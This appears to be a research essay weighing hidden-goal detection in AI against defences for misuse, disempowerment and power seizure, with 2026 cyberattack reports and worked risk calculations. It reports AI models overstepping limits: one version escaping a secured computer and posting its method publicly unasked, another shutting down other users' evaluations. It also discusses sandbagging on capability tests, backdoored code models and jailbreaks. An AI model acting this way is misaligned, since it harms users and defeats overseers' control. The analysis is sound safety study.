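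Developers can also remove hazardous knowledge from a model, most simply by leaving it out of the training data, so that a user who gets past the filters gains less. This works best for specialised subjects such as dangerous biology, which most customers never need. It works less well for hacking, because much of what an intruder would want to know is also needed to write and repair software. Someone can also restore the missing knowledge by giving the model documents or training it further.

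Further training is a particular problem for open-weight models, since the developer can't watch or stop it. Tamper-resistance researchers try to build safeguards that survive it. They simulate an attacker who alters the model's parameters or internal activity, and train the model to keep refusing despite such changes. Casper, who does this work, told Shapira that if the field could make open models ten times as resistant in the next few years, the technical problems of AI safety might be solved well enough for him to work only on governance. He did not make better detection of hidden goals a condition, which is perhaps the clearest indication he has given that he ranks it lower.

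The remaining defences protect the target. Patching closes weaknesses in software. Disease surveillance, vaccines and better ventilation would limit the damage from a biological attack. These measures work whether the attacker used a model with safeguards, a model without them or no AI at all, and they would also help against an AI system pursuing a hidden goal. A funder who is unsure which threat is largest therefore has good reason to favour them.

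### What officials reported in 2026

In May 2026, Google said that it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's software (O'Brien, 2026, *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI*). Software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, but the journalist Alexander Martin wrote on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). On 3 November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

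Three weeks later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported that the rise had begun, with three officials describing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This may be compatible with the agency's earlier statement, because criminals can switch to AI tools without the total number of attacks growing as fast. The officials blamed software built for authorised security testing, which attackers were combining with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to hosted ones.

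*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency's officials, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses and the tools gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacked before. Attackers had gained speed, persistence and low costs. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. The attacks were also noisy and so fairly easy to detect, although the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

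On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about one such tool, ARTEX. According to the alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), ARTEX had been used maliciously since at least August, including in attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning to automated attacks in general. It called ARTEX one example of a broader shift and said that campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide had been under way since at least October (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

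The December warning attributes the campaigns to people using AI, but names neither the attackers nor the agencies they attacked. It came a few weeks after widespread computer outages in the United States. Officials put most of those down to technical faults, though the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the outages appear to have come partly from the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

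Japan has the most striking figures but the weakest evidence about AI's role. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that the country's data protection regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access to personal information in the first half of October (about 52 a day), compared with 303 in the whole of September (about 10 a day) and 1,256 in the entire 2025 fiscal year. The total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population because it counts many people more than once.

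Xinhua does not mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools, and News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses* reports concerns about the possible use of AI developed in China. These are suspicions, and the breach counts don't show whether attackers used AI. Reports may also have grown faster than attacks, because one break-in at a contractor can force many of its customers to file a report. In December, Nippon.com's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reported that breaches through contractors had surged.

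Confirmed use of AI can fall far short of suspected use. The FBI could confirm AI's involvement in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, about 7%, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau said the true figure could be higher. Many victims probably can't tell whether AI wrote the messages they received.

None of these officials blamed a model with aims of its own. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. This supports the sceptics' view of ordinary misuse but is weaker evidence about catastrophes. Stolen records and interrupted services are far less serious than mass death, and the people most able to cause a catastrophe may not resemble those now stealing data.

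### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Casper's best example of why a well-made model offers limited protection comes from image generators. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which produced far more realistic pictures than anything before it. OpenAI trained it on filtered data, blocked dangerous requests, kept the model on its own servers and banned users who broke the rules. Casper told Shapira that he has since looked for online communities that regularly used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and has found no sign of any.

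Stable Diffusion followed in August. It was about as capable as DALL-E 2, but anyone could download it, and its developers had trained it on largely unfiltered internet data that included a lot of pornography. Other people then built better models, new datasets, guides and communities around open image generation. By 2026, Casper said, someone who knew the right websites could photograph him at the start of a short talk and have a fake nude picture of him by the end. He also cited a 26,000% rise in deepfake videos between 2024 and 2025, a figure he attributed to the Internet Watch Foundation. A rise that steep usually means the starting number was small, but it still shows that DALL-E 2's safeguards did little for the people in those videos.

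Casper concludes that if a dangerous AI ability is possible, people should assume that a system without safeguards will eventually have it, and try to make incidents rarer and easier to endure. He compares this with crime, which societies limit without expecting to abolish it. He expects something much more powerful than Mythos to appear from somewhere within a few years.

The comparison with crime works for harms that a society can survive one at a time, but much less well for a pandemic, because a single attack might kill millions of people before anyone could learn from it. Delaying the arrival of a model without safeguards is very valuable for such harms. DALL-E 2's safeguards held for the four months before an open equivalent appeared. If a model had a more dangerous ability, defenders could use a delay of that length to patch software or stockpile vaccines.

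### The current supply of open models

Open-weight language models now give attackers a similar alternative to hosted ones. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that many of the groups the company tracks use older open models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Johnson reports that good supporting software can make even these models powerful. The NCSC had already forecast that most attackers would adapt commercial and open-source models in the years to 2027. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports UK AISI's warning that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Mythos, one of the best hosted systems.

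ARTEX shows how hard it is to withdraw software after its release. It is a tool that directs language models, not a model itself, but it spread in the same way. Its original developer removed it from the internet in October, after reports of misuse. Copies, modified versions and a commercial edition continued to circulate, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 publicly visible installations.

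Audits, like DALL-E 2's safeguards, protect people only from the models they are applied to. A careful company can audit every model it releases while another company releases an unaudited one that is nearly as capable. Unless a law requires audits, the developers most likely to run them are those least likely to cause trouble in other ways.

But the lesson applies only partly to hidden goals. An attacker can choose among models, so the danger of misuse depends on the least guarded model that is capable enough for the attack. The danger of a takeover by a model with a hidden goal may depend more on the most capable models, because weaker ones would have less chance of defeating everyone who tried to stop them. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so auditing those few could remove much of that danger even if nobody audited the rest. Casper would disagree, since he expects any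 rogue AI to come from a careless developer or a rogue user of an open model.

### The case for doing less about misuse

Some AI safety researchers think that misuse of hosted models deserves little additional effort. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see every request, refuse some of them, ban users and change the rules quickly. OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E 2 apparently worked, which supports both this view and Casper's.

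For cybercrime and propaganda, the argument is that enormous damage would take a very large number of requests. People would notice well before the harm became comparable to millions of deaths, and governments would then find it politically easy to restrict access. For biological weapons, developers can remove the relevant knowledge from the training data. An attacker would still have to do difficult physical work, and few people are both competent enough and willing to kill on that scale. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent a disaster that customers would blame on them, so they will probably pay for much of the misuse prevention anyway. Extra charitable money would then achieve less here than in a field that companies neglect.

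The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 partly fit this argument. The attackers were conspicuous, and officials in two countries raised the alarm within months. However, they had turned to open models and resold access. Proponents never claimed that the argument covered open or stolen models, but resold access is a bigger problem for it, because a company can't keep out a banned customer who can buy someone else's access. The commercial incentive to prevent misuse is also unreliable, as Grok's undressing of strangers in images showed. And many people who know more about biology than the argument's proponents consider AI-assisted bioterrorism a serious danger.

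The argument can indirectly favour hidden-goal detection. If catastrophes are hard to cause, that is more reassuring about a human attacker, who has to think of the right questions, get each one past a filter and solve whatever the model can't, than about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control. It could plan for months, earn money and recruit helpers, and it might be impossible to switch off. A researcher who finds this persuasive would move effort from filters to preventing such an escape, which includes checking models for hidden goals.

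A moderate reply is that filters can deserve some funding without being anyone's top priority. AI safety research is growing, and a field of thousands can reasonably take on work that would make no sense for a group of twelve. What researchers study also differs from what victims need. According to CyberScoop, FBI officials say that the measures that would have stopped earlier attacks will stop the next ones too, but that updating software every three months is now too slow. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession, according to The Record.

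Some security companies are already turning clients away because they lack staff, although *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) found that not everyone in the industry agrees about the problem. Hospitals and town councils need people who can install updates and respond to break-ins. An interpretability researcher who stopped looking for hidden goals would not necessarily be much use to them. The 2026 evidence therefore supports moving money into defence more than it supports moving researchers out of detection.

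### When the danger is in the download

Suppose a software company downloads a modified version of a popular open-weight model and uses it to write code for its customers. Whoever modified the model trained it to work normally for almost everyone, but to leave subtle weaknesses in anything it writes for one government ministry. The company's employees ask for sound code and don't know anything is wrong. A perfect audit would find this kind of misuse, as it would the backdoors Ngo described.

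Simpler checks solve part of the problem. If the company wants the original model, it can compare its copy's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published. That doesn't help if the company wants a modified version, whose fingerprint will differ anyway, or if the original developer planted the goal. In those cases, the company would have to examine the model's behaviour and internals, usually without the training data that helped investigators in the experiment by Marks and colleagues. Existing methods might well miss a goal this narrow, as the results on narrow secret loyalties suggest.

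At least the incentives to audit are better here. The company in this example would be protecting itself and its customers, so companies like it would probably buy an audit that was cheap and reliable.

Detecting hidden goals can also support defences against ordinary misuse. Tests of dangerous capabilities rely on the model doing its best. If a model with a hidden goal deliberately did badly on a test of its biological knowledge, its developer might release it with weak safeguards, and a terrorist could then obtain the knowledge that the test had missed. Companies also use AI models to filter out misuse. Someone who tampered with a filter so that it ignored certain users could remove a safeguard without changing the main model.

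### A concealment share for misuse

The attackers in the campaign against the 30 targets, and in the attacks that the NCSC and the FBI described, used AI as a tool, and it hid nothing from them. The concealment share for cases like these is zero, so any positive share has to come from the exceptions.

Let *a* be the fraction of misuse catastrophes in which the attacker works through an AI system that the victims rely on, and *b* the fraction of those in which that system hides a planted goal. Let *c* be the fraction of all misuse catastrophes that happen because a model with a hidden goal deliberately did badly on a capability test. If the cases counted by *ab* and *c* don't overlap, the concealment share is *ab* + *c*.

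Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values here are estimates. The 2026 attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses in ordinary software, so *a* should be small, perhaps 10%. An attacker can often turn a victim's AI system against its owner by stealing access to it or giving it misleading instructions. Neither method leaves a goal in the model, so 25% seems generous for *b*. No known misuse incident has involved a model that hid its abilities in a test, which suggests a *c* of about 0.5%. These figures give a concealment share of 3%.

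The share falls to 0.5% with 5% for *a*, 10% for *b* and 0% for *c*, and rises to 12% with 25%, 40% and 2%. These figures exclude coups that use secret loyalties, which belong to power concentration. The figure most likely to change is *a*, which will grow if hospitals, power companies and armies hand more of their work to AI systems that other people have trained.

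## Whether alignment research makes these harms worse

In most of the misuse officials reported in 2026, the AI did what its operator asked. So research that makes models follow their operators more reliably might add to the harm. Casper gives three reasons to think so: a well-aligned model is more useful to a bad operator, people use a technology more once it seems safe, and alignment research can give companies a reputation for safety they haven't earned.

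The general premise is that no technical work is safe regardless of who uses it. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) says that no field of AI research, including alignment, is sure to help humanity. He writes that researchers would like to find such a field so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics.

### A better tool for a bad operator

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers a future AI that outdoes humans at virtually every intellectual task. If its goals differ from what its designers intended, it may take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If its goals match what they intended, whoever controls it could use it to dominate everyone else. Dominating everyone else takes many steps and an AI that reliably carries them out, so successful alignment removes an obstacle to this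 kind of misuse.

The worry about domination comes from Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies*. He suggests that democracies, if they allow such AI at all, might build a kind not aligned with any operator, with academia and constitutional courts as models. In his view, the danger of misuse follows from the definition of a fully aligned AI, which is one that does what its operators want.

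Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the harm depends on whose goals the AI shares. People are exposed to harm if the AI serves a group that excludes them, but nobody is excluded if it serves everyone whose interests count morally. Alignment also comes in degrees and may not last. An AI whose goals match its operator's today, but don't change when the operator's do, is poorly suited to a long conspiracy.

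Whether alignment work increases misuse therefore depends on the techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Constitutional AI gets the comparisons from another model. Representation engineering, which includes steering of the kind tried in AuditBench, can make a model more honest or less honest. Whoever uses these techniques chooses the direction in which they change the model. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

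Companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this an unreliable counterweight, since users keep finding ways around the refusals and a little further training can undo them. They see a similar problem with corrigibility, the property of accepting outside correction, because a corrigible system would also accept correction from someone who had stolen it.

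Some of the evidence from 2026 is more encouraging. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's own assessment, the model cooperated with misuse less than half as often as its predecessor without refusing more harmless requests. So a model can become better at following instructions and more selective about whose instructions it follows. But this does not protect anyone from the company that trains the model, which can retrain it, or from people who use open models instead.

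Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety work largely avoids the tension. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs, which makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. AI control tries to limit the damage a model can do even if its goals are bad. Another approach is to give models limited goals, because a model with the goal of having fun tonight has less reason to gather power than one with the goal of maximising pleasure for ever. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put most weight on governance, including less racing between companies, legal liability, and mandatory outside assessments before release. Such measures usually reduce one danger without increasing the other.

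They do not conclude that alignment research should stop. They write that even if every alignment technique made misuse more likely, the techniques might still be worth using if they reduced the danger from misaligned AI by more. Nobody has measured either effect. The argument is also less reassuring about badly aligned AI than it may seem, because a careless company may still find it profitable to use a system that is too unreliable for a conspirator.

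### When safer systems cause more accidents

Casper told Shapira that the worst thing about alignment is the Jevons paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, recounts the economist William Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Engines needed less coal for the same work, so it paid to use them for more work. Casper thinks alignment research can increase danger in the same way, because a company that can build a powerful system at less risk to itself or to humanity has less reason not to build one.

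The arithmetic is simple:

total risk = number of uses × risk per use

Suppose that alignment research halves the risk per use.

| | Uses | Risk per use | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research | 100 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.20 |
| After it, with the same use | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| After it, with twice the use | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.20 |
| After it, with two and a half times the use | 250 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.25 |

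Expected accidents rise only if use grows by a larger factor than risk per use shrinks, which is a demanding condition. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites estimates that self-driving cars would increase the distance households travel by 2% to 47%. Even at the highest estimate, accidents would rise only if the risk per mile fell by less than 32%. Use of AI can grow by much more than 47%. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that total spending on AI rises as unit prices fall, because companies build more elaborate systems that use more of it. But companies may respond quite differently to a fall in risk than to a fall in price.

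The economist Philip Trammell asks when a developer would respond to safety work by taking enough extra risk to cancel its benefit. In *Notes on risk compensation*, he models a developer who decides how capable an AI to release while other people do the safety work. The developer knows that a more capable AI is more valuable but also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In a simple model, safety work can make catastrophe more likely by leading a developer to build a more capable AI. Let *C* be capability, *S* the amount of safety work, and 1 − *C*/*S* the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The developer values a catastrophe at 0, a world without the new AI at 1, and a world with it at *C* + 1. With *S* = 2, the developer does best on average by choosing *C* = 0.5, which gives a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If *S* doubles and *C* stays the same, that chance rises to 87.5%. But the developer's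 best choice is now *C* = 1.5, which lowers the chance to 62.5%.

The result changes if the developer has little left to gain from taking more risk. Trammell gives the example of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was safe enough to be popular, further improvements made each flight much safer, and pilots had little to gain by flying recklessly. The evidence that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk is especially strong in stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can win the race. A well-known 1975 study found that ordinary motorists largely did the same, but many later studies of risk compensation found little or none.

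Trammell does not say whether the effect is large for AI. He suggests RLHF as a possible case, since it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models. A commenter objected that developers were holding back so little that safety work had almost nothing to offset. Trammell agreed that developers weren't showing much restraint, but thought there was a good chance they would show more in the future.

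There is now some evidence for the theoretical model. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year, it chose a wider safety margin for hacking requests while it worked on better misuse filters. Anthropic will presumably allow more requests once it has those filters, as the model predicts.

Krueger describes a related problem, the "ditch of danger", in which alignment research is most dangerous when it only partly succeeds. A badly aligned system isn't useful, so nobody has much reason to deploy it. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful well before it becomes trustworthy, and the company that deploys it collects the profit while everyone shares the risk.

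Delaying an accident can also make it worse. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares safety measures to chalk for a rock climber who will keep climbing until she falls. The chalk helps her grip, so she falls from higher up. Applying this to AI assumes that a failure will come eventually and that safety measures only postpone it. Alignment researchers hope to prevent the failure, and the comparison gives no reason to think they can't.

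### The careful guide

The closest thing to a real case is Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but whose clients want to attempt more dangerous climbs.

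Because the model was so reliable, Anthropic's staff used it more widely, gave it more powerful tools and checked on it less often. Most of the serious incidents involved earlier versions. In a test, a researcher told one version to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another version was told to stop a single evaluation and took down similar ones belonging to other users, despite warnings to be careful.

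Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Risk rose while alignment improved, as Casper fears, but the case does not show that better alignment was the cause. The model had also become much more capable, and Anthropic attributes the extra risk to its capabilities and the new uses they allow. Staff would probably have given a more capable model more work even if its alignment had stayed the same. Anthropic also did not publish how many more tasks the model received or how much less often it failed, both of which the equation requires.

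### A reputation for safety

Casper also calls alignment research "a perfect locus of safety washing", because a company can build the systems it wants, point to the accidents it has learned to avoid, and never confront the effects of its business on society. He had already complained in an April 2025 article for AI Frontiers that companies have captured AI research and so obstruct sensible policy. *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* (2024) goes further and suggests that the label "safe AI" could protect products that harm people by design, such as discriminatory insurance pricing.

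A reputation for safety is unearned if people infer more from a safety claim than the evidence supports. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating is easy to misread in this way because the threat model behind it leaves out intentional misuse and honest mistakes. The rating would be the same even if the model were very useful to criminals. But Anthropic also disclosed problems that a company that only wanted to look safe would have had little reason to publish. It said that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and that this standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

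Researchers can also get credit for safety progress that would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) recommends that developers claim to have improved safety only if they improved it more than general AI progress would have. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) asked researchers to report how much their safety methods also increase general capabilities. Both recommendations would make alignment research harder to misuse as publicity, without requiring anyone to stop the research.

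### The research Casper would stop

Because of these arguments, Casper would probably press a button to stop research on automated alignment, scalable oversight and superalignment. He told Shapira that if he secretly wanted his company to deploy powerful systems more recklessly, he would present exactly this research to the public as benevolent.

He exempts methods that only reduce what a model can do. These include his own work on suppressing dangerous capabilities, which he describes as building systems that are safer because they are "dumb in certain domains". He also sees a place for work on safeguards and accountability.

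Shapira, who also wants to pause AI development, objected on tactical grounds that campaigning against alignment research would confuse a message he already finds hard to get across. A more substantial objection is that companies want aligned models for commercial reasons. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. Casper's imaginary button would stop everyone at once, but if only independent researchers gave up the work, companies would continue whatever alignment work helped sell their products, and fewer people outside the companies would understand it.

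Casper's argument is also strongest if alignment is fairly easy, as he believes. Shapira puts the chance of catastrophe at about 50%, compared with Casper's 5 to 10%, and doubts that developers will get alignment right. For someone with Shapira's view, giving up a chance of solving alignment to discourage deployment makes sense only if deployment would stop.

### What carries over to detection

Looking for a hidden goal does not change the model, so an audit can't make it more obedient, but people can later use the same tools to do so. Representation engineering grew out of methods for reading a model's internal activity, and a probe that helps an auditor recognise deception may help an engineer adjust that behaviour. A detector would also be useful to a plotter who feared that his own AI might turn on him. Finnveden hopes that such fears will deter plotters, and a detector would make that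 less likely. The same detector could help an army discover the plot, so its effect depends a good deal on who has it.

The Jevons argument applies more directly, since a clean audit is a reason to trust a model with more work. Suppose a company gives 100 tasks to each of 100 unaudited models, 10 of which have hidden goals. Those 10 models receive 1,000 tasks in total. If an audit catches five of them, and the company withdraws every model that fails and gives 250 tasks to each model that passes, the remaining five receive 1,250. At that level of use, the audit reduces the company's exposure only if it catches more than 60% of the models with hidden goals.

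In AuditBench's hardest setting, auditors found the planted goal only 22.2% of the time on average. If real audits did no better, a clean result that led a company to use a model about 29% more would cancel the audit's benefit. Nobody has measured how much companies increase use after a clean audit, so this calculation doesn't estimate actual harm. But it suggests that auditors should publish how often they miss planted goals alongside any clean result.

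Trammell lists model evaluations among the kinds of work that may avoid risk compensation, because they can show a developer that a system is more dangerous than the developer thought. The commenter who doubted that developers were holding back argued more broadly that much technical safety research helps people agree about how large the risks are, which makes it less likely that one unusually optimistic developer will press ahead. Both points support audits that find problems. An audit that finds none encourages developers to proceed, which is a mistake if the audit missed something.

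*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that evaluating risk protects people only if someone can hold back development or deployment when the results call for it. According to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic did respond to what it learned about Mythos Preview by changing the training several times and urging outside customers not to use the model where reckless actions could do damage that is hard to reverse.

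However, Anthropic had already used earlier versions of the model internally without realising how risky they were. Its automated audits struggled to simulate long sessions on networked computers, where the reckless behaviour occurred. The later investigation found no hidden goal. That finding may well be right, but it would have been a poor reason to give the model more freedom, because the danger was recklessness.

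Audits wouldn't protect a company that ignored every one of them, but they wouldn't encourage it to deploy more either. The worst case is a company that advertises clean results and releases the model even after bad ones. Outside assessors with full access could make this harder, particularly if a regulator decided before the audit which findings would block a release. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's analysis is often critical of alignment techniques, but it gives some support to audits of this kind, because it includes mandatory outside assessments among the measures they expect to reduce both misuse and takeover.

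## How the ranking is worked out

Someone who has a concealment share for each route to catastrophe can work out roughly how much further hidden-goal detection is worth. For each route, they multiply three numbers:

value of further detection = sum over routes of *p* × *s* × *f*

Here *p* is the probability that the route ends in catastrophe if work continues at its current level, *s* is the concealment share, and *f* is the fraction of the concealed catastrophes that more detection work would prevent. A funder would do a similar calculation for other work at the same cost, leaving out *s* unless that work also depends on finding hidden goals. The funder would then give the higher rank to whichever prevents more.

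The routes must not overlap, or the sum would count some catastrophes twice. For example, a coup that relies on a secretly loyal model counts here as a seizure of power, not an AI takeover.

The table compares two people who both put the total risk at 15% but disagree about where it comes from. The figures are invented, and neither view is a particular researcher's.

| Route | Concealment share | View A: probability | View A: points that involve a hidden goal | View B: probability | View B: points that involve a hidden goal |
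|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AI | 0.8 | 2% | 1.60 | 12% | 9.60 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.1 | 6% | 0.60 | 1% | 0.10 |
| Seizure of power by people | 0.25 | 4% | 1.00 | 1% | 0.25 |
| Misuse | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Total | | 15% | 3.35 | 15% | 10.00 |

The takeover share is based on the assumptions that most AI systems would have to hide their aims until they were strong enough to win, and that a fifth of takeovers would happen in the open. The other shares are consistent with the estimates in earlier sections.

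Under View A, 3.35 of the 15 points, or 22%, involve a hidden goal. Under View B it is 10 points, or 67%.

### The number behind the disagreement

Both people use the same concealment shares, so they disagree only about probabilities, mainly the probability of a takeover. Moving from View A to View B adds 8 points through takeover and removes 1.35 points through the other three routes combined. A person could therefore accept everything Kulveit, Casper and Davidson say about harm from models that hide nothing, and still give detection high priority because they think a takeover is likely.

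The likelihood of a takeover depends on whether training produces models with their own aims, whether the models can hide those aims, and how capable they become.

The share for takeover affects the result much more under View B than under View A. In most of the 2026 incidents, models pursued their assigned tasks recklessly without trying to hide it. Someone who expects a takeover to happen the same way might halve the share to 0.4. The result would then fall from 67% to 35% under View B, but only from 22% to 17% under View A.

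Secret loyalties have the opposite pattern. Someone who fears chief executives more than presidents might raise the share for seizures of power from 0.25 to 0.6. That takes View A to 4.75 points, or 32%, while View B rises only from 67% to 69%. Under View A, about half of the danger that detection addresses would then come from coups and about a third from AI takeovers. Someone who holds this version of View A has good reason to fund tests for named beneficiaries before more general searches for scheming.

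The disempowerment share can matter just as much. Raising it to one third, the figure worked out earlier from one reading of Davidson's guess, also takes View A to 32%. The misuse share makes little difference, since raising it to 12%, the top of the range given earlier, takes View A only to 24%.

### From a share to a ranking

The ranking also depends on *f*, so a share of 22% doesn't settle it. Suppose a funder can pay for either detection or work on institutions, and the institutional work would prevent 1% of disempowerment and 1% of seizures of power. Under View A, those two routes total 10 points, so the institutional work prevents 0.1 points. To match that, detection would have to prevent about 3% of the catastrophes that involve a hidden goal. Under View B, the two routes total only 2 points, and detection would have to prevent only 0.2% of hidden-goal catastrophes to match the institutional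 work.

Someone with View A should still choose detection if they think it is more than three times as tractable, meaning that the same money prevents more than three times as large a fraction of the relevant catastrophes. Nobody can currently estimate either fraction to within a factor of three.

*f* is easier to estimate in steps. Suppose somebody audits the dangerous model in half of the cases, new methods raise the auditor's chance of finding the goal by 10 percentage points, and the developer acts on 80% of findings. The new methods then prevent 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 4% of concealed catastrophes, and detection ranks higher even under View A. If the developer acts on only 20% of findings, the methods prevent 1%, and detection ranks lower. Researchers who build better auditing tools can improve only some of these numbers, because they have little control over which companies use the tools.

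### Critch's scores from 2020

Critch worried about structural risk but rated interpretability, one of the tools for detecting hidden goals, highly. In 2020 he scored ten areas of AI research by how much contributions to them would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. Interpretability got 8 out of 10, tied for the highest score with research on holding machine learning systems accountable. Preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, got 1. He called the scores entirely subjective.

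His reasons for valuing interpretability had little to do with scheming. He thought that institutions that use a lot of AI could become opaque to one another, which would make it harder for them to cooperate and harder for anyone to govern the AI. Some transparency would help with both. He also thought that technical research could make regulation possible, because a company can dismiss a proposed rule as unworkable more easily when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists.

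Critch scored preference learning low because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and sell them things. He also thought it was not neglected, since companies would pay for it anyway. His broader objection to alignment research was that progress brings powerful systems into use sooner and leaves less time to agree on treaties. Casper later made a similar argument, but Critch did not extend his to interpretability.

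The sum above leaves out most of what Critch valued, because it counts only catastrophes that involve a hidden goal. If auditors had a working method for detecting hidden goals, legislators could more easily require audits, and rival companies or countries might have more reason to trust each other's systems. Both could reduce structural risk even if no model ever hid a goal.

Critch's 8 out of 10, though, is for interpretability as a whole rather than hidden-goal detection, and the most successful methods in AuditBench worked by prompting the model. The score also dates from 2020, when he rated interpretability's neglect at 6 out of 10 and expected this to fall to 2 by 2030, as companies found that understanding their models helped them develop products. He added that he might become less enthusiastic if all the work came to serve commercial or military aims.

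### What the surveys measured

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) came closest to ranking research by the same method as the sum. It listed 105 technical areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew, and 53 researchers rated at least one. For each area, they rated out of 5 how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The two average ratings were multiplied to give the area a score out of 25.

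Tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second, with a score of 20.22. Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion came third, with 20.19. The experts therefore rated a form of hidden-goal detection about as highly as one of the main defences against misuse.

Only four people rated the work on deception, and only three rated the weapons tests. If one of the four had rated the deception work one point lower for tractability, it would have scored 19.0 and come fifth at best. O'Brien and colleagues say that readers should treat the results as directional. They found respondents mainly by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, so many were probably rating their own field.

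The survey also covers less than a funder needs. O'Brien and colleagues counted harm as severe if it killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, a threshold far below the catastrophes in the calculation. They left out governance and research on how AI affects society, so the results can't show whether experts would move money from audits to the study of gradual disempowerment.

The survey is more useful for comparing ways of looking for hidden goals. Respondents thought that eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't say) and working out the mechanisms behind a model's reasoning were both very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. They rated tests of deceptive behaviour highly for both importance and tractability. A funder with a small budget could reasonably support those tests and leave interpretability to funders who can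 spend more and wait longer.

The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged 24 risks rather than areas of research. They expected the most severe harm over five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. That list includes competition, misuse and concentrated power but not AI systems' pursuit of unintended goals, which fits View A better than View B.

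However, these judgments can't serve as the probabilities in the sum. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations took no further precautions. Those chances add up to at least 180%. The risks overlap, because a race between companies might lead one to release a dangerously capable model that somebody then uses in a cyberattack. MIT also counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, and the world could suffer several such losses.

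The most severe risk is not always the best one to work on. One of the experts called power centralisation perhaps the most persistent risk, because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. This gives a funder reason to expect a low *f*.

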